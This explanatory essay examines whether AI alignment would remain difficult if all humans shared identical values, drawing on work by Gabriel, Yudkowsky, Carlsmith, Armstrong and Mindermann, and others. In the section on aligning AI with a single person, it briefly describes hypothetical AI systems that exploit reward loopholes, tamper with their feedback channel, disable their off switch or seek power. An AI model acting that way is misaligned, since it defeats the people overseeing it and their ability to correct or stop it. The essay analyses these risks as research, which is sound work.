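# Would aligning AI still be hard if all humans shared the same values?

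## What full agreement would mean, and where it enters the building of an AI system

AI alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence systems do what people want them to do. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who sets a machine to work without being able to interfere with it had better be sure that the machine's purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". Alignment can go wrong for two reasons. People disagree about what they want, so a system that serves one of them may harm another. Engineers may also fail to build a system that does what anybody had in mind. We can separate these problems by supposing that every human held the same values and asking which difficulties would remain.

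Much depends on what "the same values" means, and on where in the building of a system values come in at all.

### Alignment, principals and targets

Researchers use the word "alignment" loosely. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that definitions varied widely and were often shallow, and that some papers gave none. Under a common definition, which also appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a system is aligned when its goals, values and behaviour are consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Scientists still know little about what goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so most research focuses on behaviour and uses the shorter working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

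That leaves open whose intentions count. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) borrow two terms from economics. A "principal" is a person or group that hands over a task, and an "agent" carries it out for them. A principal can be a user, a company or a whole society, and one system can have several. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says Claude's principals are Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users.

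It also leaves open what exactly the system should conform to. This is the alignment target, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six candidates:

- instructions: the system does what the person tells it to do;
- expressed intentions: it does what the person means by the instruction;
- revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer;
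- informed preferences: it does what the person would want if rational and well informed;
- interest or well-being: it does what is objectively best for the person;
- values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

Even one person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests can differ from each other and from what is right. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, which was not what he intended. Intentions can rest on bad information. A smoker's purchases reveal a preference for cigarettes that the smoker might reject when thinking clearly. A rational and informed person can still want to hurt someone, and theft can be in a thief's interest without being right. Gabriel discusses these possible targets for alignment mainly for the case of one person and one system, so the choice between them does not arise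 from disagreement among people. People with identical values would not disagree about whether their machines should follow what people say or promote what is good for them, but they would still have to work out the answer.

Gabriel divides alignment into two questions, and Dale and Saad (2024) make the same split in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. The normative question is which target a system should be aligned with, and whose target that should be. The technical question is how to build a system that reliably conforms to a given target. Assuming shared values bears on the normative question. Whether it also helps with the technical one depends partly on how separate the two questions are, and Gabriel doubts that they are fully separate. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), most technical discussion concerns one person and one agent, so much technical work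 already proceeds as if nobody disagreed.

### How developers train current systems

A modern AI system learns its behaviour from examples rather than from a written set of rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of this training. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. Whenever the network makes a mistake, such as wrongly guessing the next word, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers shape it into one in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on a narrower set of examples of what they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces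 outputs, each output receives a reward or a penalty, and the algorithm makes the rewarded kinds of output more likely.

In mathematics or programming, software can often check an answer and supply the reward. For most other requests, developers rely on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare several answers to the same request and mark the best. Raters could not judge every output of a long training run, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict their verdicts, and use its scores to train the first. The method assumes, as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) puts it, that an AI can learn what humans value by observing their behaviour.

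Some developers also write down a target. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic has its Claude models criticise and revise their own answers against written principles during training, and so relies less on human feedback. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the current version of those principles, describes at length the values and behaviour the company intends for the model. A developer can then connect the finished model to tools such as a web browser and set it to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The industry calls the result an AI agent.

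Human values enter this process only through the choice of examples, the raters' verdicts, the wording of the principles, and the decision about which tasks to reward. At each of these points, a developer has to choose whose judgement to rely on. If everyone shared the same values, this choice would matter much less, though raters would still differ in knowledge and attention. Shared values would not directly change the statistics and optimisation that turn raters' verdicts into the finished model's behaviour.

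### From a desired outcome to an action

Korinek and Balwit offer a more general framework that does not depend on any one training method. They start from the economics of delegation. An employer and a worker each have their own goals, the employer cannot watch everything the worker does, and the usual problem is to find incentives that lead the worker to act as the employer wants. The designer of an AI system faces a more fundamental problem, because the designer must give the system its goals.

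What the principal finally cares about is actions. But in a fully described situation, an agent's goals determine which actions it will take, ties aside, so one can ask about goals instead. Delegation then succeeds if three things go right:

1. The principal identifies goals that really would lead to the actions she desires.
2. She conveys those goals correctly to the agent.
3. The agent translates the goals it received into the right actions.

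Korinek and Balwit illustrate the second step with Tim, who is getting ready to go out at 11 p.m. and tells his phone to "call Jon". The phone calls his boss, but Tim meant his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan". They illustrate the third step with Ted, who builds a program to screen job applications and wants it to be free of racial bias. He removes race from the data, but the past decisions recorded there were already biased, and the program learns the bias through names, addresses and schools that correlate with race.

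Nobody in either story disagrees about anything. Tim, his brother and his boss would presumably all have agreed on who should get the call.

The steps fit the training process only loosely. The first includes deciding what to ask of raters, the second includes the reward model and the written principles, and the third concerns how the model behaves in situations its training did not cover. Some methods combine two steps. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a person's goal from their behavior, so the goal is found and conveyed at the same time. The steps are still useful for locating a failure, though Korinek and Balwit themselves say that they do not separate cleanly in practice.

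### The same harm, two different failures

The three steps apply to any principal. Korinek and Balwit mainly argue that writers on alignment often fail to say which principal they mean, and they propose two terms. A system has direct alignment when it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others. It has social alignment when it pursues goals that take into account everyone it affects. The difference between the two is what economists call externalities, effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated.

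In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system for a social network and sets it to maximise user engagement, but it also makes users more politically polarised. If Mark cared about polarisation all along, he gave the system too narrow a goal, so this is a failure of direct alignment, at the first of the three steps. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on, the system did what its operator wanted but society was harmed, so this is a failure of social alignment.

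The software and the damage can be identical in the two versions. Only Mark's attitude differs, and examining the polarised users would not reveal it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues on similar grounds that a bad outcome alone cannot show that a system was misaligned. One also needs to know the target, and to have fixed it before the outcome was known.

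If Mark and everyone else had the same values, the version in which he shrugs at a harm that others deplore could not happen, because either everyone would mind the polarisation or nobody would. But he could still end up dismayed, as in the other version. He would have every reason to look for side effects and to correct them once he knew, but shared values would not help him foresee what a recommender will do to its users.

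### What "the same values" has to mean

For this thought experiment, sharing values has to mean ranking outcomes the same way. In ordinary speech, two people share a value when the same sentence describes what both of them want, but people can meet that standard and still disagree about which outcome is better. Korinek and Balwit mention two large corporations in fierce competition, each with workers, shareholders and suppliers who want their own company to do well. "I want my company to win" is true of people on both sides, but the two sides rank the possible winners in opposite order. Similarly, if everyone in the world wanted "success for me", the same words would describe what they all wanted, but they would be in constant conflict.

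The supposition therefore has to concern outcomes for the world, described without words like "me" and "mine". Full agreement means that every human ranks all such outcomes in the same way. In symbols, write x ≽ᵢ y for "person i ranks outcome x at least as high as outcome y". Full agreement holds when, for any two people i and j and any two outcomes x and y,

x ≽ᵢ y if and only if x ≽ⱼ y.

Full agreement is a very strong condition. If a win for the first company is higher on the shared ranking, the owner of the second company wants to lose. If two patients need the only dose of a medicine, the one who goes without it agrees that the other should have it.

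Full agreement is close to what Korinek and Balwit call ideal social alignment. They assume that society has complete and well-defined preferences over every choice that matters for an AI system, and that society itself builds, runs and controls the system. Social alignment then reduces to direct alignment, because society is the operator. They also consider a perfectly altruistic operator who acts on society's preferences, and warn that this person becomes a dictator if they misjudge what society wants. Full agreement largely removes that danger, because whoever runs the system ranks outcomes as everyone else does and doesn't need to guess at other people's values.

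The condition is strong, but it leaves out several things, the largest of which is shared belief. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction. On present knowledge the help may be harmless, but it becomes dangerous if a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction turns up later. Two people who rank outcomes identically could disagree about whether to permit the help, because one thinks such a pathogen likely and the other does not. A shared ranking also does not settle how much risk to accept, since people who put three outcomes in the same order may still disagree about gambling the middle one for a chance at the best. We can suppose that the shared ranking covers gambles too, which is the version most favourable to the idea that agreement would help. Even then, people may differ about which actions lead to which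 outcomes.

Agreeing on values also doesn't mean that people can put them into words. Korinek and Balwit observe that human goals are often vague, or intuitively clear but hard to express. For example, asking a machine to "make us happy" could refer to pleasure or to satisfaction with life as a whole. Everyone might recognise the better of two outcomes without anyone being able to write down the rule they were following.

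The shared ranking may also be incomplete, with some pairs of outcomes that people can't compare. Completeness is a separate assumption, which Korinek and Balwit make explicitly for their ideal case but regard as unrealistic for actual societies. Someone may prefer A to B and A to C but have no view on how B compares with C. Under full agreement, nobody else has a view on this either, so a system that has to choose between B and C gets no guidance.

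Values can also change. Großmann distinguishes the normative problem of choosing a target from the epistemic problem of finding out what people actually want and what actions will lead to, and from the dynamic problem that the target moves over time, partly because AI systems influence it. Full agreement today does not fix what people will agree on in twenty years. Agreement also does not prove that people are right. Gabriel points out that we cannot derive what ought to be done from what people believe, because they could be mistaken, and Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record gives reason to worry about machines that faithfully serve human preferences. Dale and Saad also note that because preferences vary, any target built from them requires someone to choose a procedure for combining them. Full agreement would remove that need, since any sensible procedure would return the ranking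 that each person already had.

So full agreement would settle whose values count, but it would not obviously settle much else. The next sections examine what it would change at each step of building an AI system, from finding out what people value to overseeing the finished system.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, hold that aligning AI with even one person is hard, so most of the difficulty would remain if everyone shared the same values. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) take the opposing view that people must agree on their values before a machine can share them, and that their failure to agree is the greater obstacle.

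## The argument from a single person and from goals nobody disputes

The main argument that alignment would stay hard if everyone agreed rests on cases where alignment is hard even though nobody disagrees. One form of the argument is about a system that has only one person to satisfy, and the other is about goals that almost everybody already shares.

### One person with nobody to disagree with

The single-person form runs as follows:

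1. A single person has nobody else to disagree with about values.
2. Aligning a capable AI system with a single person is hard.
3. So at least part of the difficulty does not come from disagreement between people.
4. Under full agreement, a system aligned with one person's ranking would be aligned with everyone's, but somebody would still have to align it with that ranking.
5. So alignment would still be hard under full agreement.

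The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. *Alignment of Language Agents* gives three reasons for it, all of which apply even in what the paper calls the simplest case, where the target is one individual.

Aligning AI with even one person would be hard, partly because it is difficult to define and measure precisely what a person wants. The designer has to supply some objective, and the system may exploit loopholes in it that the designer did not foresee. Suppose a woman wants to be well informed, and she rewards her AI assistant each time she finishes an article it recommends. The assistant can earn that reward as easily with gripping articles as with informative ones. She could have this problem even if she had designed the assistant herself. Developers have recorded many real cases of systems exploiting such loopholes.

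Alignment would also remain hard because even a correct objective can lead to unwanted behaviour. A system pursuing any goal may acquire secondary objectives that help it reach that goal. If it learns from a person's feedback, it can improve its score by doing better work or by tampering with the feedback channel. It may also have a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot pursue its goal after someone turns it off. These incentives don't depend on how many people endorse the goal.

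The last reason is that alignment may get harder as systems get more capable. A stronger system may find loopholes and tamper more efficiently, which leaves a person less time to notice and step in. The paper presents this only as a possibility.

Full agreement would help a little with all of this, because more people could help describe the goal and watch the system without anyone worrying that they wanted something else. But the loopholes and the incentive to tamper would remain.

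The first premise is open to question because one person's wishes can conflict. Someone may want to finish a novel and also to spend every evening with friends, and may rank the two differently in January and in June. If that counts as disagreement, the single-person case does not exclude it. The argument still holds, because a system could tamper with the feedback of a person whose wishes were perfectly consistent. But some of the reasons one person is hard to satisfy may resemble the reasons a group is.

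### Goals that almost nobody disputes

The other form of the argument allows for as many people as you like:

1. Almost everyone shares some goals, such as that AI systems should not kill everybody.
2. Nobody knows how to build a very powerful AI system that reliably respects even those goals.
3. Disagreement about values cannot explain a failure to achieve something that nobody disputes.
4. So an end to all disagreement about values would leave that failure in place.

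Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a stark version of this argument in *AGI Ruin*. It lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. Before the list, he sets a low standard for success: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment." He would accept an AI that carried out some enormous engineering task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require it to have exactly human values, to resolve moral dilemmas on which reasonable people differ, or to be provably safe.

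Yudkowsky does not think the problem is impossible. He believes that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in six months. He thinks the problem is deadly because people have to succeed on the "first critical try". Engineers can learn from their mistakes with a weak system, but not from one that kills everyone. Even if all humans shared the same values, they would still not have the textbook or a second try.

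Rivalry does add to the difficulty Yudkowsky describes, however, so his problem is harder than the one people with identical values would face. An AI that only had to be harmless would be easy to make, since it could be as inert as a sponge. Yudkowsky wants one powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI, because he expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If everyone shared the same values, those groups would all want the same outcomes. If they also agreed about the danger, they might hold back, which would give the first group more time and let it attempt something less ambitious. Yudkowsky says that having only one try would be a terrible challenge even with unlimited time, so he would presumably still expect great difficulty.

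In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, discuss whose values to give an AI. They call the question thorny but "moot" for now, because nobody can get any particular goal into an AI. They say they would love to have the problem of choosing one. They also think debating whose values to use is dangerous, because it encourages people to see superintelligence as a prize for whoever builds it first, and so to race to build it.

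Yudkowsky and Soares tentatively propose coherent extrapolated volition as the target once developers can aim an AI. The AI would work out what people would agree on if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. Where people disagreed at the deepest level, it would look for shared principles to fall back on. They would include every living human, mainly because that is the obvious choice for people who disagree about everything else.

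Calling the question moot amounts to claiming that developers need control over an AI's goals before it matters which goals they choose. Passengers in a car without a steering wheel gain nothing by agreeing on a destination, but they have to choose one once somebody fits a wheel. The claim also assumes that developers have no control at all yet, which is debatable. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later co-wrote Claude's constitution, argued that developers had already produced fairly reliable good behaviour, some of which carried over to situations outside the training data. He also stressed that this success is imperfect and may not extend to far more powerful systems. But to whatever extent developers can steer their systems, it already matters who chooses the direction.

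### A goal with no human values in it

Even "don't kill everybody" arguably draws on human values, because an AI would need to know what counts as a person and as killing. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a problem that involves no human values, which is to write a program that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an unphysically large but finite computer.

Diamond has a precise definition. A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, and it counts towards the goal whenever it has covalent bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms. If τₐ is the total time that carbon atom a spends bonded in this way over the history of the universe, the program's goal is to maximise

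U = Σₐ τₐ.

Nobody has to define happiness or fairness for this program, and it has all the computing power it needs. Yudkowsky still regarded the problem as unsolved and extremely hard.

One difficulty is that the program has to learn how the universe works, and it may arrive at a theory of physics that doesn't include the concept "carbon atom". It must then find the things in its own theory that correspond to diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this ontology identification. Another difficulty is that the computer is part of the world. The program must take into account that its actions can change or destroy the machine it runs on, and that any new agents it builds need to pursue diamonds too. Yudkowsky also considered an easier version in which the computer sits outside the world and the program need not reason about itself. He thought ontology identification would then be the main remaining obstacle,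 and this version was also unsolved.

Yudkowsky concludes from the *diamond maximizer* problem that the complexity of human values is not the only reason alignment is hard. That seems right for the kind of alignment he has in mind, but the problem sets a very high standard by requiring an exact formula for an agent that pushes a single quantity to its physical limit. Developers today never write such a formula, and most would be content with a machine that made a reasonable amount of diamond when asked. That nobody can specify the perfect maximizer is weak evidence of how hard it is to build the modest machine.

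### What the argument leaves open

If the premises hold, both forms of the argument show that agreement is not enough for alignment. They do not show how hard alignment would still be, or that disagreement is a minor problem.

The cases of the single person, the undisputed goals and the diamonds are all evidence that some difficulty would remain if everyone shared the same values. They can't show how much difficulty disagreement adds, because none of them involves disagreement. A person could accept everything above and still think that disagreement is most of the problem.

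Showing that disagreement is minor requires comparing it with the technical problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the technical problem is so severe that it outweighs everything else. If everyone dies no matter which goals the builders choose, it hardly matters that they could not agree on the goals. Some people support this claim by arguing that human value is fragile, but that idea also complicates the case for treating disagreement as secondary.

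### Carlsmith's objection

According to Yudkowsky, human value has many parts, and a future that lacked just one could be worthless. If an AI gave people everything they valued except variety, they might relive one perfect experience forever. If it left out contact with reality, they might spend their lives in a simulation. If it left out consciousness, it might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value more generally as fragile if slightly different value systems lead to importantly different places under extreme optimisation.

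The reasoning behind this is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people use it as a target. Let U be what someone truly values and V a slightly wrong copy of it that an AI pursues. Among familiar options, whatever scores well on V tends to score well on U. But a powerful optimiser searches a much larger space, full of options unlike anything people have met, and there the two may come apart. If they come apart completely, then learning that an option has the highest possible V says nothing about its U:

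E[U | V is at its maximum] = E[U].

The right-hand side is the average value of an option drawn at random from the whole space. Most possible arrangements of matter have no value to anyone, so this average is close to zero.

Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, observes that this reasoning applies to people as much as to machines. Let U be one person's values and V another's, and the same conclusion follows. His objection can be set out in steps:

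1. Extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values leads to a nearly worthless future.
2. Powerful AI systems will optimise to that extreme.
3. So a small error in the values that engineers give such a system is ruinous.
4. Any two people's values differ at least slightly.
5. So a system that perfectly served one person would be ruinous from another person's point of view.

Step 3 makes the technical problem look so severe, but it depends on steps 1 and 2, which also lead to step 5 if people differ. Anyone who argues this way that the technical problem is severe therefore has to accept that disagreement is just as severe, or explain why human differences are an exception.

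Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt that they are. Some of his own friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with life in a simulation, so by Yudkowsky's standard, acting on their values would destroy everything worth having. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, would agree about most everyday choices with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then head for opposite ends of the map.

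The usual explanations of how AIs will end up with bad goals also seem to fit people. Soares expects the first artificial minds to be messy tangles whose eventual goals depend on exactly how they sort out their inner conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that reality corrects a mind's false beliefs but not its wrong goals. Carlsmith replies that human minds are tangled too, and that reality does not correct their goals either. Many human desires also favor particular people, as when Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

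By the same reasoning, people should not trust even their future selves, because a person's values change a little after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith does not accept that conclusion. He thinks many humans with unlimited power would do far better than a "paperclipper", the stock example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. He treats the absurd result as a reason to doubt the premises, and suggests that much of the trouble comes from imagining any single agent with total control. People with different values live together now partly because none of them has total control.

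If value is fragile, full agreement would remove a problem as serious as the technical one. But the agreement would have to be exact, because people who agreed about nearly everything could still ruin the future for one another.

The objection is weaker against the argument from undisputed goals. Yudkowsky's minimum standard in that argument is that somebody survives, and hardly any human would use great power to kill everyone. Expecting an AI to be dangerous also doesn't depend on believing that value is fragile, because almost any ambitious long-term goal gives a system some reason to seek power. So the case for a serious technical problem still holds, but the objection removes one common reason for thinking that disagreement is a small problem by comparison.

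### Replies to the objection

Some replies deny that human differences are deep. People might converge if they knew more and thought for longer, and Carlsmith's friends and Yudkowsky would then eventually agree about boredom and simulations. This reply would help the persistence argument more than any other, because it would shrink the problem of disagreement without changing the technical problem. Carlsmith calls it a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Anyone who gives this reply also has to explain why reflection would bring people together if, as Yudkowsky holds, it can lead an AI almost anywhere.

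Another possibility is that selfish desires saturate. A person can enjoy only so much food and comfort, so even selfish people with a galaxy's resources might devote most of them to impartial ends. Carlsmith regards this as another unproven hypothesis. He also asks why engineers could not build AIs whose values saturate too, if saturation solves the problem for humans. If they could, the technical problem would also be easier.

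In a discussion headed *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that people often want other people's wishes to be met. If part of what Sally values is whatever Bob values, then a future built to her wishes contains much of what he cares about, even though their tastes differ. Another reader imagined a world where everyone wants tasty food for themselves and cares nothing for anyone else. These people could still all support an AI that feeds everybody. Both suggestions show that different values need not be ruinous, but they don't show that real people care about each other enough, or that what they want is usually so easy to share.

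Katja Grace, a researcher whom Carlsmith cites, doubts that value is so fragile. She points out that the standard examples involve a specific kind of small difference, in which something important is missing altogether. Someone describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a system that has learned from many pictures of faces makes much subtler mistakes. Grace expects the same of a system that learns human values from examples. She also thinks the worry depends heavily on an AI taking over suddenly, with its values fixed from then on. If AI systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct errors faster than that influence grows. Grace presents these as her own doubts and has no measurements to settle them. If she is right, small technical errors and small human differences both matter less.

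The last reply concerns how hard an AI optimises. One of Carlsmith's readers argued that if adding powerful agents with different values to the world were dangerous, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which seems false. Another answered that the comparison fails because ordinary people don't optimise the universe to extremes. That answer suggests we could avoid the danger by not building AIs that do.

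Carlsmith develops this idea in his 2025 essay. An AI free to reshape the whole future without correction might need exactly the right values. But developers could aim instead for systems that follow instructions and refuse to do things like seize power or resist being shut down. These refusals would filter the AI's possible actions, and a filter can tolerate some error. Carlsmith compares this to recognising a cat in an unusual photograph, as opposed to producing the most catlike image possible. A slightly odd concept of a cat is usually good enough for recognising one but might give strange results when producing the image. Similarly, Bob and Sally may disagree about what honesty requires in bizarre hypothetical cases, but that is little reason to expect Bob to be dishonest in a real case where one would trust Sally.

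Carlsmith admits that this rests partly on intuition, and that a system with an ambitious task might find harmful methods that its rules fail to exclude. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems whose motives people do not understand. But if his approach works, the engineers' errors and the differences between people need not be fatal, though Bob and Sally would still have to decide whose instructions the system follows.

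## Finding out what people value when they all value the same things

Suppose Bob and Sally ranked every outcome the same way. A developer building a system for them would still have to find out their ranking, though not choose between their preferences. Since people often can't put what they value into words, the developer, or the system itself, would have to infer much of it from what they do and say.

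### A game in which nobody disagrees

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats this inference as a game between a human and a robot. A reward function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Both players receive the same reward, which comes from the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function. The robot starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the functions the human might have. Each player sees what the other does. The robot gets more reward once it knows what the human wants, so it has a reason to learn, and the human, who shares that reward, has a reason to teach it.

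The game goes further than full agreement among humans, because the machine shares the goal too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI, unlike the conflict between an employer and a worker, comes entirely from a gap in information, because a designer who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute that, since they think nobody can yet give an AI any particular goal. But the game assumes that problem away, so the only difficulty left is finding out what the human wants.

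In one example, a woman needs paperclips and staples. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Her θ is 0.52, but the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and would make 90 paperclips. Those are worth 46.8 to her, but 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to make one of each herself. She gives up 0.04, but the robot then infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each.

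Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if no machine were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that people can sometimes teach better by acting differently. But finding the best strategies for both the person and the machine in this cooperative game takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces that computation by an exponential factor and solves larger versions of the game. Its method also removes the need to assume that the human is rational.

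Full agreement would make the robot's task easier because it could learn the shared θ from anybody, whereas people with different values would each need a θ of their own. But the philosopher Ruth Chang doubts that the approach works even with one person. In her draft paper *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025), she points out that the machine will at some point treat its learning as complete, and nothing guarantees that it has learned the right thing. She also thinks people would struggle to convey all the unstated limits on what they want. For example, someone who says she wants to go to the store probably doesn't mean every day.

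### What behaviour can't reveal

More observation helps only if the observer knows how a person's values lead to her behaviour. A chess player who loses most of her games may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose, and her moves could be the same in both cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. Let π be the player's policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, and let R be her reward function. Let p be her planner, which is whatever turns her reward function into behaviour, including all her biases and blunders. An observer can learn only that

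p(R) = π.

Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

So a player with the opposite goal and the opposite skill makes exactly the same moves. Her moves would also fit a player who wants nothing and moves out of habit, or a perfectly rational player who wants to make precisely those moves. Every reward function fits, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward function and produces π.

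Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows π perfectly. Asking her would not help either, since her answers are part of her behaviour. Full agreement would not solve the problem, because even if a thousand players had the same reward function, an observer could still pair any candidate for that function with a planner for each player that explained that player's games.

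A system that guesses wrong about what people value could do a great deal of damage. One measure of that damage is regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy would have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result that, whatever a system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. A system that can't rule out any reward function therefore can't rule out regret that large.

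Scientists face a similar problem, because many theories fit any set of data. They usually prefer the simplest theory, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the chess player has to generate her whole policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. "She moves out of habit and wants nothing" adds almost nothing to the policy, so it is about as simple as possible. "She wants to lose and plays well" is only slightly longer than "she wants to win and plays badly", because it only adds two minus signs.

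They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would find sensible is much more complex than these, because human errors are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of these people would have to include how strong the effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

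An observer therefore needs assumptions that do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. That works for a chess player whose blunders are random. But if she loses her queen to the same trap every week, a system that assumes random mistakes will eventually infer that she likes losing it. Some researchers have instead modelled particular biases, such as short-sightedness, and inferred a person's preferences together with the bias.

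Another approach is to look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which beats almost anything he could have, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She must be judging his hand by the odds if she wants the money, or by his confidence if she wants to flatter him by letting him win. Her action is the same either way, but the calculation differs, so an observer who could see the calculation might be able to tell what she wants. The observer would still need to know what the parts of the calculation stand for, which is hard when it happens in a brain.

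People nevertheless judge each other's aims all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions, and developers could try to copy those. But people who fully agree about outcomes may not fully agree about these assumptions. For example, two people could want the same things for the chess player and still disagree about which of her moves were mistakes.

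### The same goal with different beliefs

A person and a machine with the same goal can still judge a situation differently because they believe different things about it. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi proposed a model for studying how much they would have to communicate to resolve this. The latest version of the model is in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026).

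In the simplest case, two agents face one task with D possible states, and a function f gives each state a score from 0 to 1. Both agents use the same f, but they do not know which state they are in, and they have different information and priors. They tell each other what score they expect, and each updates on what it hears. They succeed if their expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

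Nayebi proves that two ideally rational agents can always succeed within

O(D + 1/(ε²δ²))

messages, where O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The first term covers the messages they need to arrive at a common prior. The second covers the messages they need to agree once they have one, and it does not depend on the number of states.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system describe patients by 30 yes-or-no features. Then D is 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. At one message a second, and ignoring the constants, 1.07 billion messages would take 34 years, while 10,000 would take less than three hours. Nearly all of the bound comes from the doctor and the system starting with different beliefs, and each additional feature doubles that part.

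The doctor and the system might not need 34 years. That figure comes from a rough upper bound on how many messages one particular method needs in the worst case. Another method might need far fewer, and most cases are easier than the worst one. Real patients also fall into patterns, so a doctor doesn't have to treat a billion combinations of symptoms as unrelated.

The 2026 version also gives lower bounds on how much communication some cases require. The bound that covers every possible method is of order MN² log(1/ε) bits for M tasks and N agents. It does not contain D, and for the doctor and the system it comes to about a dozen bits, again ignoring constants. D appears in a lower bound only for a narrower class of methods, in which each message can shift beliefs only by a limited amount and the agents build their common prior in a specific way. Nayebi states that result for two or more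 tasks.

The model's other assumptions are optimistic. Its agents are perfectly rational and truthful, and in the basic version they have unlimited computing power. Nayebi argues that agents who learn from limited samples will miss rare but very harmful states. He concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a short list of objectives instead.

Full agreement would reduce the number of agents who have to take part. For M tasks and N agents, the first term of the upper bound is MN²D. If one person could speak for a hundred, N would fall from 101 to 2, and that term would shrink by a factor of about 2,550. The number of tasks and states would stay the same. The one person could speak for everybody's values, but she would not know everything that the other ninety-nine know.

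### Options that nobody ranks

Even a shared ranking may be incomplete, so that some pairs of options have no ranking to discover. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may think that neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law should make law the better choice. Often it doesn't, which suggests that the careers weren't equal. Philosophers call such options "on a par".

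A reward function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or ordered. A system that watched the person choose law would probably infer that she preferred it. If she later chose music, it would infer that she had changed her mind or made a mistake.

Chang instead proposes designing machines to give genuinely hard choices back to people. She thinks people's values develop partly through how they respond to such choices. If she is right, their answers don't reveal preferences they already had, so no method of inference could have found those answers beforehand.

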